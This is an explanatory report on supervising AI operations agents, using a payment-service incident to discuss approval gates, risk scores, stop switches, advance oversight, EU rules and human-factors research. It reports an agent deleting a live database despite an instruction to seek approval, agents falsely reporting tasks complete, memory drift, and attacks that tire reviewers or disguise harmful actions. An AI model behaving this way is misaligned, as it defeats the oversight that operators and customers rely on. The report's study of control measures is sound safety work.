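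| Budgets | Tool calls | Tool calls and diagnosis time | Risk and time | Risk and frequency of actions |

The contract for rung *k* is *C*ₖ = (*T*ₖ, *R*ₖ, *G*ₖ, *U*ₖ, *B*ₖ), one letter for each row of the table. A run satisfies the contract if its record contains all the required evidence, it stayed within budget, every change passed the gates, and the agent followed the rollout and audit rules. An operator can check all this from the log of a single run. An agent that rolls back the payment release without the required approval has broken its contract, even if payments recover.

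The contract is a proposed template, and nobody has yet shown that it works as a whole. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 13 operational systems: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent checks, and none of the five planner-executors went through the full sequence of proposing a change, having it checked independently, carrying it out and rolling it back. The individual controls have been in use for longer. For example, long before language models existed, network engineers were using software to check new configurations before installing them.

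### Advice

In the payment incident, the least powerful agent might tell the on-call engineer that the new release probably caused the delay. The engineer then needs to know what this conclusion is based on and how far to trust it.

Bilal and colleagues sort sources by trust. Approved policies and configuration baselines are authoritative, while runbooks, tickets and reports on past incidents are advisory. Chat logs and text from outside the company are untrusted. An agent may use untrusted text to think of an explanation, but it needs an independent check before using that text to justify a change. The agent should also give the date of any runbook it relies on, because one written before the payment service had a cache could wrongly recommend a restart.

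A specific statement of uncertainty is much more helpful than a bare "80% confident" because it shows the engineer what to check next. For example, the agent could report that memory use began to climb after the release, that the release is therefore the most likely cause, and that nobody has yet looked at the servers still running the old version.

The agent's account of its reasoning cannot replace sources. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), cites Anthropic research suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. A link to the memory graph lets the engineer check the claim without relying on that account.

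### Read-only investigation

An agent that chooses its own queries also needs limits on where it looks, how much it spends and when it gives up. For the payment incident, the company could let it read the telemetry and release records of the payment service, checkout and the queues between them, but not card numbers or customer records. Bilal and colleagues advise against giving agents general command-line access by default, since it would let them do far more than investigate.

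The company might allow the agent 40 queries and 15 minutes. When the agent reaches either limit, it should hand over what it has found, including the explanations it has ruled out, so the engineer does not repeat the work. Bilal and colleagues list other reasons to stop: essential evidence is missing, observations keep contradicting one another, the data cannot settle the question, or the next step would exceed the agent's authority. If traces point to checkout and memory graphs point to payments, calling an engineer may be more useful than running another 20 queries.

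A budget works only if every pass through the agent's loop uses some of it. Bilal and colleagues warn that an agent might never stop if it kept producing empty or repeated plans without advancing any counter. A limit on queries alone has this weakness, because an empty plan contains no queries. A time limit enforced by a separate program would still end the run.

### Approved changes

Suppose the agent may roll back the payment release once an engineer agrees. The engineer needs to see exactly what will change, and the agent must be unable to proceed without approval. Bilal and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer a fixed bundle of information instead of a chat transcript. For the payment service it might contain the following:

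| Part of the bundle | In the payment incident |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Replace release 52 with release 51 on 40 payment servers |
| Preconditions | Release 51 is still available and can read orders stored by release 52 |
| Completed checks | Company policy, compatibility with checkout, a trial on a test system |
| First stage | Change two servers and watch them for ten minutes |
| Rollback triggers | Return to release 52 if more than 1% of calls fail |
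| Evidence | Links to the memory graphs and the release record |

An approval gate stops the agent until a person or an independent check allows the next action. The gate has to be in software that the agent cannot bypass. The Replit agent that deleted a live database had been instructed to get approval, but no software enforced that rule.

Automatic checks can reject some changes before anyone spends time on them. One gate that Bilal and colleagues describe allows a change only if it complies with policy, keeps the system's required properties intact and has a low enough risk score. The score is

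*Risk* = *α* × *blast radius* + *β* × *novelty* + *γ* × (1 − *coverage*).

Blast radius is the change's potential impact, novelty is its distance from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how much of the change the tests exercise. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.3, and the weights are 0.5 for blast radius, 0.2 for novelty and 0.3 for the untested share (1 minus coverage). An ordinary payment rollback with a blast radius of 0.3, novelty of 0.1 and coverage of 0.9 scores 0.20 and goes to the engineer. A rollback that also converts stored orders, with a blast radius of 0.8, novelty of 0.7 and coverage of 0.4, scores 0.72, and the gate rejects it.

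The result depends heavily on the weights. If blast radius had a weight of only 0.2, a familiar and fully tested command that deletes the whole order database would also score 0.20. A company therefore needs absolute prohibitions as well as a score, which is why the policy check is a separate condition. Passing the gate shows only that the change satisfies the properties someone thought to check.

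Those checks have to cover the rollout as well as the final state. Partway through the payment rollback, releases 51 and 52 run side by side. If release 51 cannot read release 52's messages, payments may fail for ten minutes even though each release works by itself. An engineer's instruction may also be ambiguous, since "roll back payments" could mean restoring only the program or its traffic settings too. If both interpretations would pass every check but route traffic differently, Bilal and colleagues want the agent to ask the engineer which one they mean instead of choosing a reasonable default.

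#### Approving a plan instead of each step

Reviewers can save time by approving several steps together. Osprey, the general-purpose agent software that Hellert and colleagues tested in a particle accelerator's control room, lets operators do this by showing them the whole plan before it runs. In one case, an operator asked for the range over which a set of adjustable magnets had moved in the past three days, and for a script to move each magnet across that range and back while measuring the beam's size.

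The software found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, looked up the range and wrote a script for a 30-point sweep. Preparing this by hand normally takes an expert a couple of hours. Reviewing one plan and one script is also much quicker than approving each magnet movement.

Osprey's operators can turn plan review on or off with a short command while the software is running. Skipping review is convenient for read-only analysis, and every step that controls the accelerator still needs approval. A company that copied the feature without such a rule would have to decide who may turn review off. Hellert and colleagues do not report how often reviewers caught a faulty plan, so the case shows that plan approval is workable but not how much safety it adds.

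*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a similar workflow proposed for network studies at RTE, France's grid operator. A planning agent proposes the steps of a study, and an expert validates them before other agents run the simulations. The agents ask for validation again when the study enters a new round of actions. The agents' tools depend on the user's role, so staff who operate the grid would not get tools for altering its structure. RTE has run only preliminary tests, all in simulation.

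### Why people cannot approve everything

Suppose a company's agents propose 400 actions a day, and an engineer takes two minutes to review each one. The reviews take 13 hours and 20 minutes, nearly two people's full working day. If 60 proposals arrive in one hour during an outage, a single engineer can review only 30 of them in that hour, and the last repair waits about another hour. Cutting each review to 20 seconds would reduce the daily total to about two and a quarter hours, but an engineer could hardly open the memory graph in that time.

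According to Bengio and colleagues, both Perplexity and Anthropic, which make agents, told a US government consultation that people who confirm many actions begin to approve them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only actions that have a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

#### Approval by risk and reversibility

In Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues likewise recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can approve actions in advance, monitor an agent as it works, review its actions in batches, or have other AI systems help with oversight. The table applies this approach to the 400 proposals, using invented numbers.

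| Type of action | Number a day | Oversight | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and easy to reverse, such as saving logs | 330 | Review a sample in a daily batch | 20 minutes |
| Limited disruption, such as restarting one server | 55 | Run automatic checks first; engineers monitor and can interrupt | 30 minutes |
| Serious or hard to reverse, such as rolling back a release | 15 | Approve each one, at ten minutes apiece | 150 minutes |

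Oversight now takes 200 minutes, a quarter of the original time, but each serious action gets five times as much attention. Some products already use such tiers. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

One objection is that somebody has to classify the actions correctly beforehand. Rolling back the payment release is easy to reverse at first, but may not be once the new version starts storing orders in a different format. If the agent does the classifying, an error of judgement can also remove the approval step. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question how an agent can reliably identify consequential actions. Ordinary software can avoid part of this problem by classifying each action by its tool and target. Any deletion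 in the order database would then need approval, whatever reason the agent gives.

Small actions can also add up. For example, repeated restarts can hide the memory leak, though no single restart would be sent to an engineer for approval. Limits on how often an agent may repeat an action would expose the pattern. Attackers are harder to guard against. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Reviewers are better protected if separate software generates the summary from the actual change.

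These objections mostly concern how to sort the actions. They do little to justify requiring approval for every action, which tires reviewers even more and leaves them less time for the few decisions that matter.

### Closed-loop action

Once an agent may act without asking, its *action envelope* replaces the engineer's approval. The envelope specifies which actions the agent may take, on which targets and within what limits. For the payment service, it might allow the agent to restore the previous release, but only on payment servers, within 24 hours of a new release, and if the new release has not changed how the service stores orders. The agent could do this once per release, and never during the holiday sales.

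Bilal and colleagues suggest four further conditions that software could check before each action: latency is likely to stay within its limit, enough of the *error budget* remains, the number of affected users is below a maximum, and essential services will stay reachable. The error budget is the amount of failure that the service's objective permits. If 99% of a million daily payment calls must finish within half a second, up to 10,000 may be slower. The company could forbid the agent to act once fewer than 2,000 more slow calls are allowed that day, because a mistake might then make the service miss its objective.

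The agent should still begin with a small part of the system, for example by restoring the old release on two of the 40 servers and continuing once their latency has been normal for ten minutes. Ten minutes is too short to show whether the slow memory leak has gone, but waiting hours to change the other 38 servers would prolong the outage. The agent should therefore keep the incident open and watch memory for several more hours. Auditors then review incidents together on a schedule. If they see that the agent has rolled back four payment releases in a month, they should ask why faulty releases keep reaching customers.

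#### Checking that it is still the same agent

An agent that keeps a memory can change after its company has approved it, even if nobody alters its software. For example, if payment latency fell after each of the last five restarts, the agent might store the lesson that restarts fix latency and stop looking for leaks. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking new information before it enters long-term memory and saving copies of the memory so that staff can restore them. They also recommend monitoring that runs independently of the agent, since an agent that has drifted may report that everything is normal.

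#### A stop switch

The stop switch has to be outside the agent's control, and it has to do more than stop the agent. If an engineer halts the payment rollback halfway, 20 servers are left on each release, which may be worse than running either release on all of them. Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point. They say whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary.

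Graduated responses make people less reluctant to intervene. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which Bengio and colleagues describe, first slows an agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. At the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, however, the user has only an emergency off-switch, so an engineer who just wants the agent to stop handling refunds would have to shut it down completely.

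### Long-range goals

A six-week payment database migration is difficult to supervise with either approvals or a stop switch. Approving each of 500 steps would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. Reviewing only the overall result could reveal a problem too late to correct it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should therefore do much of the oversight before the agent starts.

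Suppose an agent manages a researcher's correspondence and has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, whom the researcher has a duty to supervise. The researcher could not prevent this pattern by checking refusals one at a time, and would have to tell the agent beforehand that students take priority.

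#### Fixing the limits in advance

Baum and colleagues call the document that sets these priorities a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, which the table applies to the database move.

| Part of the agenda | For the payment database |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Move every order before the holiday sales; losing no orders matters more than the date |
| Authorisation boundaries | Copy orders and move up to 10% of reads; never delete from the old database |
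| Considerations | Avoid leaving the refund team without working tools at its busiest times |
| Escalation triggers | A difference between the databases, a delay of over three days, or a newly found service that uses the old database |

The agent works within this agenda, then people inspect what it did, revise the agenda and let it continue. For a six-week job, the company should schedule inspections in advance, perhaps once a week, instead of waiting for an event to trigger one. A reviewer might find that the agent has postponed the refund service's move three times, each time for a sensible reason, and that the delays now threaten the deadline.

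When a trigger fires, the agent has to hand the work back to the engineer in a usable condition. It should finish or reverse the current step, then report which orders it has copied, where traffic is going, and which assumptions it has not rechecked. Without that report, the engineer could spend the first day finding out what the agent did.

An agent won't necessarily follow a written agenda, so Baum and colleagues rely on training the agent to respond to it, on restrictions built into the agent's design, and on outside controls such as permissions and monitors. For the database move, the outside controls are probably the most dependable. If the agent has no permission to delete from the old database, the company doesn't have to trust it to interpret the agenda's rules on deletion correctly.

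#### Objections to oversight in advance

Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every case, and say an agenda needs to state only what people can already state, in a form they can revise. Their answer works for mistakes that people can correct at the next inspection. It is weaker for irreversible steps, where people learn what to revise only after the damage is done, so the rules for those steps should be strict from the start.

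Another objection is that an agenda may create an illusion of control. A company could write a document, hold weekly meetings and file the minutes without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework can make this easier to recognise but cannot prevent it. One test would be to change a rule in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Inspection also takes time that companies may not provide. A system that produces a million justifications fails Baum and colleagues' standard if no human can read them, even if each one is correct. They say that even a well-designed deployment will fail in practice if it requires too much of an overseer who lacks support.

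Their strictest conclusion is that companies should postpone high-risk agents that cannot meet the framework's conditions. They cite a test of live agents that found 11 kinds of failure, including false reports that a task was complete. Postponement seems right for an agent whose duties need broad judgement and whose mistakes could hurt people. For the database move, it would often be enough to reduce the agent's authority, for example by letting it copy and compare orders while engineers move the traffic.

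Baum and colleagues also hold that the person in charge must answer for harm within the scope of the role, even when that person is not at fault. Answering for harm means explaining and justifying what happened, and blame follows only if the explanation fails. If the agent loses orders despite a careful agenda, the engineer in charge must answer to the affected customers, and the agent's supplier may have to as well. Baum and colleagues do not settle who should pay compensation.

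### Autonomy certificates

A company buying a payment agent may find it hard to tell how independently the agent will behave. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A government institute, a nonprofit or a private company could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate.

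If the developer later gave the payment agent a tool for editing orders, the certificate would no longer be valid. The developer would have to submit a new case, though the issuer could review minor updates faster. The rule is sensible, but agents whose models and tools change every few weeks might spend much of their time without a valid certificate.

The larger weakness is that Feng and colleagues' levels rank the user's role, not how much damage the agent could do, so an operator would also need a list of permitted actions. In their example, an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs only a simple approval to do so pose similar risks, despite being at different levels.

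### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use and risk, and has no separate categories for query-answering, monitoring and planning agents. Article 14, its main rule on human oversight, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design those classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Baum and colleagues, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state.

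Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, and Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Requiring approval according to an action's risk, or setting limits in advance, could therefore be acceptable. Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14, but leave open whether an agent that fails their conditions would break the law.

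#### Critical infrastructure and the exemption

The Act classes some operations agents as high-risk because they work on critical infrastructure. Its list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component protects the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety. Picault and Goubet read the Act as requiring human oversight for power grids because grids are critical infrastructure. That reading is prudent for a grid operator but broader than the list, which does not include every AI tool the operator uses.

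Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. The exemption can apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, that only prepare for a person's assessment, that improve finished human work, or that look for departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review. Providers who rely on it must document their reasons. An agent that files a grid's maintenance reports would probably qualify, but one that recommends which power line to disconnect probably would not, even with read-only access, because operators might act on its advice.

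An agent's authority is therefore a poor guide to its legal position. The Act's explanatory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components, so an agent that only alerts staff to dangerous pressure could be high-risk. By contrast, an agent that restarts an online shop's payment service without asking anyone would fall outside the critical-infrastructure category, though other laws may still apply to it.

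None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Operators who install an agent now may well still be using it when the duties begin, so choosing one that people can monitor and stop would be cheaper than adding those features later.

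#### Official guidance

Security agencies have published advice that applies sooner but is not binding. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers risks from an agent's behaviour, its components and its connections to other systems (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*). According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies recommend building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. For the payment service, starting with lower-risk tasks would mean letting an agent investigate incidents before letting it change anything.

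Separate guidance covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. US and Australian agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with international partners in December 2025. It keeps people responsible for safety, advises against letting language models make safety decisions, and calls for ways to fail safely. This is stricter than most advice for online services, which makes sense because a wrong command can injure someone or break a turbine, and a rollback cannot repair either kind of harm.

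Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, updated in May 2026 and also voluntary, focuses on individual actions. Bengio and colleagues report that it calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour or limits set by the user. For the payment agent, a rollback during the holiday sales would be high-stakes, and deleting stored orders would be irreversible. The company might set its own limit on changes to refunds. A fifth restart in one night would count as outlier behaviour and bring in an engineer, even though each restart is harmless and easy to reverse.

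## How well people supervise automated systems

Human approval protects a payment service only if the person approving can recognise a bad change. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying how people supervise automated systems, mostly in aircraft, process plants and laboratories. Their findings give some reason for concern about how well engineers supervise agents, though hardly any of the studies covered operations work with language models.

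### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make its operators' job harder. The designer automates every task that has a known solution and leaves the operators the rest. They have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which is when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

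Operators who supervise an automated process get little practice controlling it by hand. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly in a few movements, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who only watches for years can become a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people best recall what they use often. They learn it properly only by acting on the process and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

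The same could happen in online services. An engineer who has traced 50 slow payments by hand will probably notice an odd diagnosis from an agent, but a newcomer who has only read agents' diagnoses may not.

A person who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this. An engineer woken by an agent at 3 a.m. may have to decide within minutes, with very little information.

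Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Asking operators to write down readings hardly helps, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the automation because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator has no good way to check each decision and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

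Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. A controller that corrects for every small change keeps the readings normal until the fault is too large for it to correct. The restart rule hides the payment leak in much the same way. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators have the fewest chances to learn on the job.

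Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) later described a similar pattern, the automation conundrum, in which operators know less about what is happening and are less likely to take over successfully as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of industrial plants and cockpits and did not report a new experiment. Her point about hand movements hardly applies to engineers who type commands, but her points about diagnosis and current knowledge apply much better.

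### Automation bias, situation awareness and skill loss

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, such as restarting the checkout service because an agent wrongly identified it as the cause of a fault. It can also make them miss a problem, such as slow payments, because no alert arrived.

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. An engineer might see that memory use has reached 80%, understand that a leak in the new release is the cause, and expect an outage within two hours. An engineer who sees only the 80% has lost most of this awareness. Skills fade more slowly than awareness, and their loss affects what people can do even when they know what is happening.

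These failures can be hard to tell apart after an accident. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg. A review of complacency by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, includes the crash as an example of a pilot relying too much on automation. According to slides by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A clearer display might have prevented the wrong entry, but it does little to help a pilot who has stopped checking it.

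### Experiments on taking over

In a typical experiment, people work with an automated aid until it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) cites one such experiment, a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, automated a navigation task to different degrees. When it failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. People who had kept more control lost less awareness, which suggests that working out a decision themselves prepares people for a failure better than being given one.

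In their 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues expressed each result as a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the measure rises consistently with more automation) to −1 (it falls consistently).

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
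| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect was strong in the 1995 study, with correlations of −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. But results varied among the experiments behind the averages. Awareness fell with automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, was unaffected in four and rose in two. Workload rose with automation in two of the 12 that measured it. A U.S. Air Force review of about four decades of experience also lists extra mental work as a drawback of automation, because people have to deal with more complex systems.

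The harm seemed greatest when automation began to choose actions instead of only supplying information. Six of the 18 experiments compared these two kinds of system. Their average correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured that performance.

An alarm that names the failing service helps engineers analyse the problem, and one that also recommends a rollback helps them decide what to do. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* counts the alarm with advice as more automated. A copilot at L1 on the scale by Zhao and colleagues may already recommend actions, so limiting an agent to advice may not keep its engineers in practice.

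The main challenge to these findings comes from nuclear power. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported a simulator experiment in which licensed operators used four versions of a computerised procedure system, from manual to highly automated. They concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

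Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, not the procedure system, and that an aid that works properly might well help operators deal with a broken valve. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. When the operators rated their own experience, they did report the predicted problems.

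The reply is convincing about this experiment, but the effect remains unproven among professionals. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its relevance to real workplaces an open question. Findings on drivers who supervise partly automated cars also conflict. Vasta and Biondi (2025) began their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier results differed on both workload and how often drivers look away from the road.

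### How people approve and interrupt AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes detailed records of how people supervised Claude Code, a language-model agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of continuous work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

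Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user has caught a mistake. Users supplied missing context or a correction in about 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures may also partly reflect which users stayed with the product.

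Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude Code asked more questions as tasks became harder, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but an agent that is confidently wrong about the payment leak may not ask any.

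By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not prove that they had stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal.

The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, it replaced the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

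The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. An engineer changing a live payment service would presumably take more care, though nobody knows how much more. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check. Still, if engineers refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would approve nearly six in ten of those commands.

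Many users had already loosened the approval requirement themselves. By June, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A rejection may only mean that someone wanted the work done differently, but the contrast suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

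### What is missing from operations

No published experiment appears to have measured how often on-call engineers or control-room staff notice when a language-model agent is wrong. The Nissist study involved 20 on-call engineers but did not test whether they caught the system's mistakes.

Bilal and colleagues drew on 185 records in their survey of network and IT operations. They labelled research on people and automation as evidence from other fields, so that readers would not mistake a principle from aviation for a tested result about operations agents.

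On-call engineers could be better or worse supervisors than paid testers. They know their services and have to answer for outages, which should make them more careful. But they also work at night, with several alerts open and customers waiting, and Bainbridge noted that people solve problems less well under time pressure. Engineers have followed bad advice in some reported outages, as Amazon says happened on its retail site, but we can't tell from such reports how common these mistakes are, because nobody reports the times an engineer read bad advice and ignored it.

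### The likely failure at each level

An agent's authority affects what its supervisor has to do, and therefore how supervision is likely to fail.

| What the agent may do | What the person has to do | Likely failure | In the payments team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and advise | Judge a diagnosis | Accepting wrong advice | The engineer restarts checkout because the agent blames it |
| Make approved changes | Judge each change | Approving by habit | The 60th request of the night deletes stored orders, and the engineer approves it |
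| Act in a closed loop | Notice that something is wrong | Missing a silent failure | Restarts hide the memory leak for weeks |
| Pursue a long-range goal | Judge a plan built on old decisions | Being unable to judge the plan | In week five, nobody remembers why the refund service has to move last |

The most direct evidence is on people approving actions by habit, and it comes from Claude Code. Evidence on how people handle wrong advice comes from a long history of laboratory experiments with simpler aids. The case that people miss silent failures depends more on Bainbridge's reasoning and on studies of attention.

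There is little experimental evidence on how well people judge a plan that is weeks old, so conclusions about it have to rest on argument. Baum and colleagues use Sheridan's division of a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues compare the supervisor to a manager who sets goals and reviews the results. A manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation, but such a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how it behaves afterwards.

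Lack of time also makes supervision harder. If plant operators needed up to half an hour to learn the current state of a process, an engineer will need much longer to reconstruct six weeks of a database migration. An engineer with only an hour will probably approve the plan because nothing has gone wrong so far, which is weak evidence that the plan is safe if the risky steps come last.

### Remedies and how well they have done in tests

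Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) warn in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and better design can themselves make the problem worse. Four remedies seem promising for operations agents, but the evidence for them is uneven.

#### Showing evidence before the conclusion

An agent could show the memory graphs and the release time first, and give its diagnosis only after the engineer has named a likely cause, so that the engineer can compare the two. This order seems to be untested for operations agents, and it would slow urgent repairs. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still reached their own decisions and then had the extra work of checking the computer's.

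Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing people what the automation is doing, known as transparency, helped when the automation controlled individual components. The same benefit did not appear in a further experiment, in which the automation carried out the steps of procedures. An agent working through a runbook is also carrying out a procedure, so a clearer display may not be enough for people to supervise it well.

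#### Practice drills

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. An on-call engineer could similarly diagnose one old incident a week without the agent. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses.

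None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis let people experience an automation failure during training. The experiments therefore cannot show how much such drills would help, and they may overstate the harm among well-trained staff.

Drills could also include false diagnoses, to measure how many the engineers catch. Planting false diagnoses in live work would be riskier. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

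#### Fewer and better alerts

Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and the drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers suggests that a mass of requests does too. But people who saw 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who saw only a few. The testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, when they had seen few requests. Cutting alerts is therefore worthwhile but unlikely to be enough.

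#### AI-assisted review

Automatic review has done best in tests. Claude Code's check uses a separate classifier to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic gave it the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and the published figures can be compared with the testers' results.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
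| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automatic check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The check would have left people with the cases they were worst at, much as Bainbridge described in 1983. People might do better if they knew that every request reaching them was doubtful, but the experiment did not test that.

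Results from real use also favor the automatic check over manual approval, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

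In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals are unsafe but points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that an earlier version missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported.

The check also reduces people's contact with the work. Claude Code runs nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. When it needs help, its user may have to catch up on far more than before.

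Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its own experiment gives little reason to think that an ordinary permission request would make them review carefully. Users seem more willing to challenge plans, so a company could present each of these changes as a short plan with the evidence and the rollback attached. It would still have to test whether its engineers reject bad plans more often than good ones.

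## What evidence justifies giving an agent more authority

A high approval rate is poor grounds for letting an agent restart services without asking, because the engineers who approve its requests may have stopped checking them. The company needs evidence of what happens when the agent acts, and very little such evidence is public.

### Evidence grades

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0 to E4 by the setting of the test. The table applies their grades to an agent that restarts the payment service.

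| Grade | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: Concept | A written design for the agent | That the design is feasible | Whether the agent works |
| E1: Benchmark | The agent handles leaks that researchers planted in a test application | How it compares with other agents on the same cases | How it copes with faults that arise naturally |
| E2: Replay of past incidents | The agent works through the records of last year's payment incidents | How it does on a realistic mix of faults | How it would do without hindsight |
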